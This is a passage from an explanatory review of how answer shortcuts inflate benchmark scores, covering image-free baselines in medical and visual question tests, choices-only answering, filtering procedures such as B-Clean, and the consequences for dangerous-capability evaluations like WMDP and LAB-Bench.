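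The 70–80% figure makes the problem look larger than it is because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep 71% of its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues also write that the accuracy without images was always larger than the accuracy that images added, but the counts they give for a later experiment don't quite fit this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of the questions in MicroVQA, the microscopy test, correctly without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. Still, 32.1% is well above the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, and GPT-5.1 reached 43.8% without images.

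### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

The most striking result in *Mirage* involves *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a generated set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the radiologists' reports and never received the X-rays. It first turned each report into bullet points, then turned those into questions with four options. Nearly three-quarters of the questions ask which finding is present or which is absent.

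Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it scored higher than all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the questions before this training.

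For ReXVQA's human comparison, three radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty, answered questions on 200 sampled cases and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%. They had the X-rays but, unlike the text-only model, hadn't studied 100,000 questions by the same writer. The network that beat people on DAQUAR had the same kind of advantage. Pal and colleagues had reported that MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored 83.8% on the same cases, and called this a milestone in which AI surpassed experts at reading chest X-rays. MedGemma may well read X-rays, but outscoring the residents doesn't establish that if a model without the X-rays can also do it.

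It is not known in detail how the wording reveals the answers. Reports tend to rule out the same few conditions, so the correct answers to questions about absent findings may be repetitive. Consistent with this explanation, Phi-3.5, a small general-purpose model, scored 79.5% on questions about absent findings but only 36.4% on questions about findings that were present, and close to chance on questions about measurements.

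Pal and colleagues checked their questions, but none of the checks they describe involved trying to answer without the X-ray. Specialists found more than one valid answer in 10.8% of an early sample of 120 questions, mostly in those about absent findings, and the team revised its prompts and removed such questions. A later review of 200 questions found only one that didn't match its X-ray.

Like the train-on-the-test-set procedure for templates, the experiment shows what a model can learn from the text of many similar questions. It doesn't show that Gemini or MedGemma learned the same patterns, or that they relied on them when they had the X-ray.

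### Telling a model to guess

Researchers running a blind test often tell the model that the image is missing and ask for its best guess. MicroVQA's designers used this kind of test to remove questions with language shortcuts. Asadi and colleagues blind-tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, with and without such an instruction. Its accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the instruction in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

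The researchers suggest that a model which behaves as if it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing. This is possible, but they tested only one model this way, GPT-5.1, and didn't examine its internal workings. The instruction also asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which might have changed its answers.

Adding a test's name to the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind scores on both tests where the researchers tried it. Whatever the reason, a blind score depends on the prompt, so a low one may only mean that the prompt was a bad one for guessing. It is safer to try several prompts and treat a blind score as a minimum for what the text gives away.

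### Where blind models do poorly

Visual tests vary widely in how well models can answer them without the images. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 960 questions from ten visual tests, with every question reduced to two options. The models scored between 57% and 94% with the images and between 49% and 60% without them. Random guessing would score 50%. In the run without images, some models received only the text, while those that require an image received a plain grey one.

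The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% with images and 55.2% without. By the measure used in *Mirage*, it kept 59% of its accuracy. But correcting for guessing, with *g* at 50%, reduces the blind score to about 10% and the score with images to 87%.

Several things could explain why these models did so much worse without images than those in *Mirage*. Many of the questions are about the positions of objects or small visible details, so medical or academic knowledge is of little help. Kang and colleagues also limited the models to very short replies, while Asadi and colleagues let theirs reason at length. Finally, an average over ten tests can hide a high score on one that is guessable without images. A tenth of the questions come from SugarCrepe, on which a text-only model had scored 82%.

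The study also provides some direct evidence that the models used the images. The researchers recorded which questions people missed after seeing the image for 80 milliseconds and which they missed when they could look for as long as they liked. With images, the more accurate models tended to miss the same questions as people who had time to look. Without images, the models' mistakes didn't resemble those of any group. The overlap was modest, though, and much smaller than the overlap between one person's mistakes and another's.

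### Why the two scores can't be subtracted

Asadi and colleagues call a model's blind accuracy the "non-visual component" of its performance, which treats the score as the sum of a part that comes from the text and a part that comes from the image. They also say they don't claim that models never use images.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without images and 80 with them. The images may have corrected 20 answers and spoiled none, or corrected 40 and spoiled 20. The difference between the scores tells us only the balance:

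score with the image − score without it = share corrected − share spoiled.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge why AI agents fail, uses the same relation and reports both parts for this reason.

Even a full count of corrected and spoiled answers doesn't show how the model reached the answers it got right both times. Someone asked the colour of a fire engine will guess red without a photo and, given one, will look at it and still say red. Finding out whether people look requires a photo of a yellow fire engine.

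Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran this kind of experiment on natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In this task, a classifier can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI with only the hypothesis and 91% with both sentences. They selected questions that a simple model or the hypothesis-only RoBERTa answered correctly, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the label changed. In one original premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the rewritten premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

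A model that ignored the premise would give its old answer and be wrong. The version of RoBERTa trained on both sentences got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six label changes. It got only 42% right when a neutral hypothesis became true, so the wording of the hypothesis still seems to have misled it at times. A classifier that used only words and short phrases from both sentences got 16% right overall.

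Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score shows that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input, but not that it is. They compare the situation to training a person. Someone who has to learn the task with the premises covered up can only learn to cheat, but the same person may learn to do it properly when given both sentences.

The answer depends on the task. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes a test that takes less effort: replace one part of the input with the same part of another example, and check whether the model's answer changes. The results were more mixed than Srikanth and Rudinger's, and reliance on partial input varied with the task and the data.

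For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent is to keep the options and change the question. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* collects questions that share the same options but have different correct answers, so a model that uses only the options can't get them all right. Models ranked similarly on these questions and the original ones, so success from the options alone didn't explain which models ranked highest.

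### Working out the missing question

A model can also succeed by inferring the missing question, as in the soda can example. Balepur and colleagues tested this and other explanations in *Artifacts or Abduction*. To check for memorised answers, they gave models the question with the options left blank, or with the correct answer repeated four times. A model could then pick the right letter only by remembering it. Accuracy barely rose above the majority baseline, so recall of the letter was probably not the main explanation. They also showed the options one at a time. On MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions, models did worse this way than with all the options together, which suggests they had been comparing them.

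Finally, the models had to guess the question and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 picked the correct answer after writing a question that one of the options could answer. Its question matched the real one in 42% of these cases.

Newer models are much better at answering without the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested 12 models, some of which write out long reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 chose correctly from the options alone on 55.7% of ARC questions. The researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning from three models and sorted them by strategy. Some relied on trivial clues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts about the options, ruled out false ones or tried to infer the question. On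 ARC, inferred questions matched the real ones 83% of the time when the model picked the right answer and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

Trivial clues were more common in wrong answers than in right ones, but they sometimes led to the right answer. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

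This evidence is reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects how the model chose its answer. The reasoning passed three checks, including one in which models mentioned clues that the researchers had planted among the options. *Mirage* gives a reason for caution, since models there also wrote convincing reasoning about evidence they didn't have, such as invented kidneys and crowds. But a question that matches the real one is harder to dismiss, because the model must have had some basis for it.

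A model that answers correctly without the question may be remembering the test item from its training data. In *Does Question Really Matter?*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models and attributed most success from the options alone to this kind of contamination. They replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions on the same subject. If a model had chosen the correct answer because it was more familiar than the others, it should still have chosen it after the swap. But Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU without the question fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which they took as a hint that models remember particular sets of options. However, mixing in unrelated options also makes the missing question harder to infer, so we would expect the same drop if models were inferring the question from the options.

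In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained a model on MMLU questions from 15 subjects. Its accuracy when shown only the options rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, which shows that contamination can have a large effect. Accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 subjects that weren't in the training data, so the model can't have memorized those answers and had apparently learned something about what correct options look like. The experiment doesn't show how much of the original models' success came from memorized answers and how much from patterns in the options.

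These explanations have different consequences for the score. A model needs no knowledge of science to pick the odd one out or remember a leaked answer. But a model that can work out the question from what the four options have in common probably knows the subject fairly well. The *BenchMarker* audit therefore did not count an item as having a shortcut if the models had correctly guessed its question. Balepur and colleagues found that the remaining shortcuts gave no clear benefit to models that had the full question. Ten models averaged 77% on the items with these shortcuts and 77% on the others.

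### A low score doesn't clear a test

Researchers have also relied on partial-input tests to vouch for a dataset when models fail them. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed why this doesn't follow. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI (A, C or E) and one to each hypothesis (B, D or F). The pair of words gave away the label:

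| Premise | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word by itself gives any information about the label. A model with only one of the sentences can't use the code, but a model with both can score 100% without understanding either.

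Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in the real SNLI dataset. A model based on BERT scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the questions that the hypothesis-only model had missed. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction. In similar training examples, children were smiling at a camera.

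The researchers call this an artifact because a single noun looks useless to a person. One could also call it a sensible guess, since people usually smile for photos. Either way, the question wasn't meant to test it, and a hypothesis-only model can't reveal it. For the same reason, question-only tests of VQA missed the rule that a racket in the photo means "tennis".

### Deleting everything a model can guess

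Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean to repair visual tests. Each model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and test the models with images on the remaining questions. They applied B-Clean to three tests with three models.

| Test | Model | Without images | With images | With images, after B-Clean |
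|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 67.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 72.8 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 52.3 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 23.2 |

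The procedure deleted 74–77% of the questions. This looks like a severe verdict on the tests, but lucky guesses account for much of it. If three models guess independently among five options, the chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − (4/5)³ ≈ 49%.

B-Clean would therefore delete about half the questions in a five-option test that contained no clues. With four options, as in MMMU-Pro, it would delete 58%. It would delete more if more models were added to the comparison.

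GPT-5.1's score on the remaining MicroVQA questions is even harder to interpret. It got 37 of 240 right (15.4%), while random guessing would get 48 on average. Random guessing would score this low only about one time in 20, and a model with the images should have done better than chance.

The explanation is that the usual chance level no longer applies. B-Clean keeps a question only if every model's guess was wrong. Suppose a model answers a share *v* of the remaining questions from the image and falls back on a guess for the others, which succeeds at rate *r*. Its score is

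*v* + (1 − *v*)*r*.

On an ordinary five-option test, *r* is at least 20% for a model that guesses at random. After B-Clean, a model that falls back on the same guess it made without the image is always wrong, so *r* is zero. A completely blind model that answers consistently could score 44% on the full test and 0% on the filtered one. The filter keeps questions where the typical answer is wrong, such as those about green bananas and yellow fire engines. It therefore also penalises a model for giving the typical answer when an image is unclear, which Schwartz and Stanovsky defended as sensible.

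B-Clean removed most of the MicroVQA questions that GPT-5.1 got right only with the image. According to the published counts, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly without images and about 641 with them, so at least 185 questions went from wrong to right when it received the image. B-Clean kept at most 37 of these, because GPT-5.1 got only 37 of the 240 remaining questions right. It removed at least 148, or four-fifths, because one of the other models had guessed the answer. Some answers may have changed by luck between the two runs, but the image still seemed to help GPT-5.1 most clearly on these questions.

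The remaining questions were also unusually hard for GPT-5.1. By the same counts, when given the images, it correctly answered at least 43% of the deleted questions that it had missed without them, compared with 15% of those that remained. Like HellaSwag's filter, B-Clean also tends to keep faulty questions. Suppose 30 of the 1,042 questions had wrong answer keys. Good models would usually miss them with or without the image, so most would stay in the test, and their share could rise from 3% to more than 10% after filtering. Many MicroVQA questions also test more than vision. Of the 1,042, 420 ask for a hypothesis and 230 for an experiment, so a model may fail because it doesn't know enough biology.

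A common check is to delete the same number of questions at random, as Brown and colleagues did for VSI-Bench. If GPT-5.1 answered a random 240 of the MicroVQA questions, it would again score within a few points of 61.5%, which would prove that the fall to 15.4% didn't come from having fewer questions. But a random selection contains right and wrong guesses, and easy and hard questions, in their original proportions, so this check can't separate the loss of shortcuts from the effect of keeping only questions on which the guesses were wrong. The same problem affects Cao and colleagues' proposal to remove multiple-choice items that models can answer without the question.

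Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering, not as absolute measures. After filtering, Gemini-2.5-Pro moved 1.1 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 moved 2.0 points ahead of Gemini-2.5-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM, but with about 400 to 500 questions left in each test, differences this small could easily be luck. It is more noteworthy that GPT-5.1 lost an eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro, but that could reflect either fewer shortcuts or an unfavourable selection of questions.

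Pairing images, as in VQA v2, avoids this problem, because the likely guess can still be right for one image in each pair.

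## How do shortcuts affect tests of dangerous capabilities?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model has knowledge or skills that could help someone cause serious harm, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Companies use these tests when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to switch on. Researchers also need them to check whether a method for removing hazardous knowledge from a model has worked (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026, *ABC-Bench*). Many of the tests are multiple-choice, so a model might get some answers right without having the hazardous knowledge.

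Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is the hardest kind of release to undo because the company can't recall the copies people download. In its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta compared its programming model, CWM, with three models that anyone could already download. On the biology questions in WMDP, a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, CWM scored 78.1% and the others scored between 83.2% and 86.4%. From this and other tests, Meta concluded that releasing CWM's weights was unlikely to add to existing risks.

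Shortcuts distort a comparison between models less than they distort a single score, because a clue in the answer options can help all of the models, though it may help some more than others. Meta also used tests without answer options, such as BioLP-Bench, in which models look for mistakes in laboratory protocols. CWM scored 17.7% on BioLP-Bench and the other models scored between 12.5% and 25.0%, so Meta's conclusion didn't depend on WMDP alone.

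### Where the questions come from

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a human-written test with 4,157 four-option questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The project cost more than $200,000. Publishing hazardous questions would help attackers, so the writers asked about related knowledge instead, such as research that someone would need to understand first.

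LAB-Bench tests practical skills in biology research. One part, SeqQA, is about biological sequences such as DNA. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a successor to LAB-Bench, describes SeqQA as a variety of "formulaic tasks". An invented example in this style is "How often does the letter G appear in this sequence?", with a new sequence each time.

Language models often write the questions in cybersecurity tests. For *CyberMetric*, Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues (2024) divided more than 100,000 pages of standards, books and research papers into chunks and had GPT-3.5 write ten questions about each chunk. The final test has 10,000 questions, each with four options.

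Developers still report results on these tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined three safety reports from spring 2025. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included WMDP and three parts of LAB-Bench, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included four parts of LAB-Bench, with SeqQA in both reports. OpenAI's report on o3 used ProtocolQA, another part of LAB-Bench, with the answer options removed. Meta used WMDP and LAB-Bench in 2026.

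CyberMetric is also still in use, and not only to test for dangerous capabilities. In *RedSage*, Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) used it to show how well their cybersecurity assistant had learned the subject. They list it with other knowledge tests, including SecEval, which has more than 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They also added 30,000 questions that language models wrote and rated.

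### Answering WMDP without the questions

The most detailed check for shortcuts in WMDP comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers filtered documents about dual-use biology (research that people could use for good or harm) out of the training data, then trained language models from scratch to see whether they would stay ignorant of the subject. They planned to measure this with WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, so they also checked how easy the questions were to guess.

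Always choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues then gave three existing models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Contamination probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP was released.

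All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly. If each had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions (1,273/4³). Even if each had kept its actual accuracy but its successes had been independent of the others', the number would have been about 179 (1,273 × 0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501). Something in the options of these questions must therefore have led different models to the same correct answer.

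It could have been a clue in the wording or real knowledge of biology. Consider an invented question about how honeybees survive the winter, with these options:

- They fly south in large flocks.
- They cluster together, shiver to stay warm and live on stored honey.
- They sleep at the bottom of ponds.
- They turn back into larvae.

Without seeing the question, someone who knows nothing about bees might choose the second option because it is the longest, while someone who knows about bees could choose it because the other three statements are false. Both would get the same choices-only score.

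O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 questions as shortcut questions and treated the other 868 as a more robust test. Their filter was looser than B-Clean, which deletes a question if any one model guesses it. It removed a question only if all three models guessed it, so the test kept many questions that one or two models had guessed. From their published figures, the three models' choices-only accuracy on those 868 questions works out at about 34%, 29% and 27%. Random guessing at 25% is therefore still a reasonable baseline, although Llama 3.3's 34% suggests that some clues remain.

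### How much of the drop came from guessable questions?

O'Brien and colleagues tested two filters. In the main stage of training, both removed every document that contained at least two words from a list of specialised biology terms. In a shorter final stage, the strong filter did the same, while the weak filter used a second program to check the flagged documents and restored many of them. The table shows the resulting models' accuracy, in percent, on WMDP's biology questions.

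| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

The weak filter lowered accuracy by 11.6 points overall, with drops of 16.5 points on the shortcut questions and 9.3 points on the others. The unfiltered model answered 672 questions correctly and the weakly filtered model 524, a difference of 148. Shortcut questions make up 32% of the test but account for 67 of those 148 answers, or 45% of the drop.

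This doesn't mean that 45% of the drop was spurious. The filter removed text about biology, so if models had answered the shortcut questions only by noticing long options, their accuracy on those questions should have stayed about the same. It fell sharply, which suggests that the unfiltered model used biological knowledge on many of them. To check whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on another 98,764 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the difference between them remained.

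But the filter may not have removed everything that made the shortcut questions easy. The model lost 34% of its advantage over random guessing (25% accuracy) on the shortcut questions and 51% on the others. We would expect a smaller relative loss on the shortcut questions if some correct answers came from clues such as length, which removing biology texts does not eliminate. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two percentages would have been equal if the model had answered about 27 more of the 868 questions correctly.

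The shortcut questions also affect which filter appears to work better. On the whole test, the strong filter reduced the score more. On the 868 questions, the weak filter did slightly better, though the difference is only about seven answers. Someone who saw only the overall scores might accept the loss of useful biology texts for a benefit that comes entirely from the guessable questions. (The strong filter's results on the two groups imply an overall score of 39.3%, slightly below the published 39.9%, but this doesn't change the comparison.)

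### Hiding the options

O'Brien and colleagues also created a cloze version of the test, which never shows the model the options together. A program gives the model the question followed by one answer and measures the probability the model assigns to the answer's words. It does this for each of the four answers and selects the one with the highest log-probability divided by length. Dividing by length keeps short answers from being selected just because they are short, as SugarCrepe's shorter captions were. The cloze version omits 197 questions that make sense only with the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

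The table compares the unfiltered model with three of the six existing open models that O'Brien and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages.

| Model | All questions | Without shortcut questions | Cloze version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 52.8 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 61.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6 | 61.4 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 64.6 | 46.3 |

Removing the shortcut questions lowered every model's score by 8 to 10 points but did not change the ranking of the seven models. The cloze version, which hides the answer options, lowered scores much further and changed the ranking. Gemma-3 led the unfiltered model by eight points on the full test, but the two scored about the same on the cloze version.

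The format also affected conclusions about safeguards. The filtered models scored at about chance on the cloze version, which suggests that filtering had worked well, but they still scored above chance on the 868 multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking, a method that trains an existing model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text, did better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and worse on the cloze version. A company choosing between the two methods could reach opposite conclusions depending on the test it used.

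O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar disagreement when they attacked the filtered models by altering their internal signals. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze version. They speculate that the attack made the models better at multiple-choice tests in general. If so, the higher score didn't show that the attack had restored hazardous knowledge.

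In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the models even less able to answer correctly. This often raised the models' scores instead. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect the text made the models more familiar with biological terms and better at exploiting patterns in the tests. They didn't confirm this, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about small gains on such tests.

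The cloze version can also be inaccurate, because a model that can produce the correct answer may assign low probability to the option's wording, and an option may sound unnatural for reasons unrelated to its truth. Answer matching avoids both problems by grading the model's free-form answers.

### Two ways a high score can mislead

An inflated score can cause a false alarm. Suppose a company treats 40% on WMDP's biology questions as a sign that a model needs stronger safeguards. A model that knew no biology and always chose the longest option would score 46%, so the company might restrict a harmless model. Biologists and students could lose a useful tool, and people might take the next alarm less seriously.

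Shortcuts can also hide the success of a removal method. Suppose a model knows 20% of the answers and chooses the longest option for the rest. By the formula in the first section, with *g* at 46%, it would score 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.46, or about 57%. If a removal method then erased all of its hazardous knowledge, its score would fall only to 46%. An evaluator who expects a model without this knowledge to score 25% would wrongly conclude that the method had removed only about a third of it, because the model's lead over random guessing would have shrunk from 32 points to 21.

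The opposite mistake is also possible, because a method could lower a model's score without removing any knowledge of biology if it only made the model worse at using clues in the options. O'Brien and colleagues' two groups of questions help detect this, because such a method should lower scores most on the shortcut questions.

One way to distinguish reliance on clues from knowledge is to give the original and altered models the answer options without the questions. If both choose the longest option equally often, the removal method hasn't changed that habit. If the altered model can no longer recognise false statements among the options, it has probably lost knowledge.

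Shortcuts matter most for middling scores, like those of the small models O'Brien and colleagues trained, and can explain less of a very high score. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick answered 86.4% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, or about 1,100. Even if it got all 405 shortcut questions right without any knowledge of biology, it must have answered at least 695 of the other 868 (80%) correctly. Shortcuts alone are therefore unlikely to cause a false alarm at this level. It is harder to work out what knowing the answers to such a quiz would allow someone to do.

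### Machine-written questions about biology and cyberattacks

The evidence about WMDP comes from questions written by experts, and machine-written questions may have different faults. To check the machine-written questions in CyberMetric, Tihanyi and colleagues used Falcon-180B, another language model, to look for grammatical errors and irrelevant questions, and three further models to flag answers that might be wrong. Human experts then spent more than 200 hours on the flagged questions and found outdated facts, questions with several correct answers and references to figures that the test-taker couldn't see. Tihanyi and colleagues estimate that 2–3% of the final questions still have such problems.

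These checks make the questions more accurate, but they don't measure how easy the answers are to guess. Tihanyi and colleagues also spread the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. As with the template tests, this doesn't stop a model from using other clues, such as which option is longest.

Tihanyi and colleagues gave 80 of the CyberMetric questions to 30 volunteers. Nine people with no experience in cybersecurity averaged about 47%, well above the 25% expected from random guessing, and the best of them scored 63.75%. Two other beginners, who scored 83.75% and 87.5%, were excluded because the two had used GPT-3.5. The remaining nine may have beaten chance by using everyday knowledge of computers, clues in the options, or both. Running models on the options alone would help separate these explanations. High choices-only scores on other machine-written tests are a reason to check CyberMetric,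 but they can't replace a measurement on its own questions.

Newer language models can still produce questions that are much easier than intended. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) tested whether methods for removing hazardous knowledge also damage harmless knowledge close to it. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions about biology and 100 about cybersecurity, and told it to match the technical depth of WMDP. The table shows two small models' percentage scores before any removal.

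| Model | WMDP, biology | GPT-5.2's questions, biology | WMDP, cyber | GPT-5.2's questions, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.1 | 100 | 44.4 | 97 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.9 | 98 | 41.8 | 96 |

A human expert confirmed that the cybersecurity questions were relevant, correct and safe, while only language models checked the biology questions. The reviewers also agreed that the questions tested high-level expertise. Yet models that missed about a third of WMDP's biology questions got almost all the new ones right. The facts may have been more familiar than the reviewers thought, or the options may have given the answers away. Diamant and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

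If a model's score on these questions falls sharply after a knowledge-removal method, the method damaged something. But if the original model scored 100% partly by recognising clues, the fall may exaggerate the loss of expert knowledge. And a model that keeps a high score may have kept only the easy facts.

O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of research papers. To avoid giving away the answers, they told it not to make the correct answer the longest and specified which letter should be correct. This is a sensible precaution, especially since the longest answer was often right in WMDP. But it addresses only the clues the designers already know about, and a model may not follow the instructions perfectly.

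### Replacing multiple choice in LAB-Bench

Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that LAB-Bench used multiple choice to make grading easier. Their new version, LABBench2, has more than 1,900 tasks. Most require open answers, so a model can't solve them by comparing options.

The new sequence questions, SeqQA2, still come from templates. A biologist wrote a template for each of 20 types of task, and each template became 20 questions with different sequences or data. Some tasks have many valid answers, such as designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark which stretch a laboratory reaction should copy. A program checks the model's primers by simulating the reaction. Producing primers that work in the simulation is much harder than recognising them in a list.

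Models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on corresponding parts of LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues removed the answer options, but they also wrote many new questions and made the tasks more realistic, for example by requiring models to find a paper before answering a question about it. They attribute the drop to the combination of changes and don't estimate how much came from removing the options, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of shortcuts alone.

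Questions with open answers can still contain shortcuts that come from their templates. A counting template could favour one answer, as VSI-Bench's counting template favoured "2", unless the designer checks the answers within each template. Tests that check a design by simulation are better protected, because a habitual answer rarely works for a new sequence.

Another way to make guessing harder is to let several options be correct. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses three biology tests of this kind to assess the risks of an open model. In one, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. Random guessing on each statement would succeed on average once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten. A model could still use clues, for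 example if true statements were usually longer, but it would have to be right about every statement.

Changing a test's format can change its results considerably. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which models chose a single answer, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%. As Reed and colleagues note, the test's developers later required all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change. But someone who relied on the easier, single-answer version would have missed evidence that o3 was more capable than o1.

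### What a quiz says about real risk

Even without shortcuts, a quiz would test knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the biology tests of eight companies. They found that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In their view, many WMDP questions resemble a science quiz. In ProtocolQA, models have to find mistakes that the test's designers put into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

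Ho and Berg consider a low score on such tests a good sign and a high score highly ambiguous. Li and colleagues had already said much the same about WMDP, because a model that knows the facts may still be unable to combine them into the steps needed to make a weapon. Shortcuts strengthen this asymmetry by adding another harmless explanation for a high score. A model that scores poorly despite the shortcuts probably knows little, provided it was trying to answer.

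Meta's tests of CWM and three other models show how large the gap between knowledge and practical skill can be. All four scored between 61% and 71% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but none fully broke into any of ten practice computers. Meta gave the models only basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt, so the break-in results may understate what they could do.

Ho and Berg thought the existing tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, partly because the tests leave out hands-on laboratory skills and access to equipment. But they didn't conclude that the risk was low. In their view, the tests made the danger plausible enough that Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4.

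Liu and colleagues have since run more practical tests, in which AI agents, models that can use software tools, carried out three tasks in molecular biology, including writing a program for a laboratory robot. Automated checks assessed the agents' output. After correcting for refusals, all the models tested did better than the median human expert on every task. In three laboratory trials, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA each time, although a person had to pass error messages back to the model. Clues in the wording of answer options can't explain these results.

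These results show why it would be a mistake to dismiss all evidence of dangerous capabilities just because some quizzes are easy to guess. However, the agents did worse on a task without a published method to follow, so the results don't establish that they can do everything an expert can.

### What developers would need to report

Readers can judge whether shortcuts affected a result only if developers explain how they tested the model. Reed and colleagues compared the three safety reports from 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. STREAM asks developers to state, among other things, the number and type of questions, how they prompted the model, how well people scored, and what result would rule a danger in or out. At least one report fully or partly met 16 of 23 criteria, but no evaluation came close to meeting all of them.

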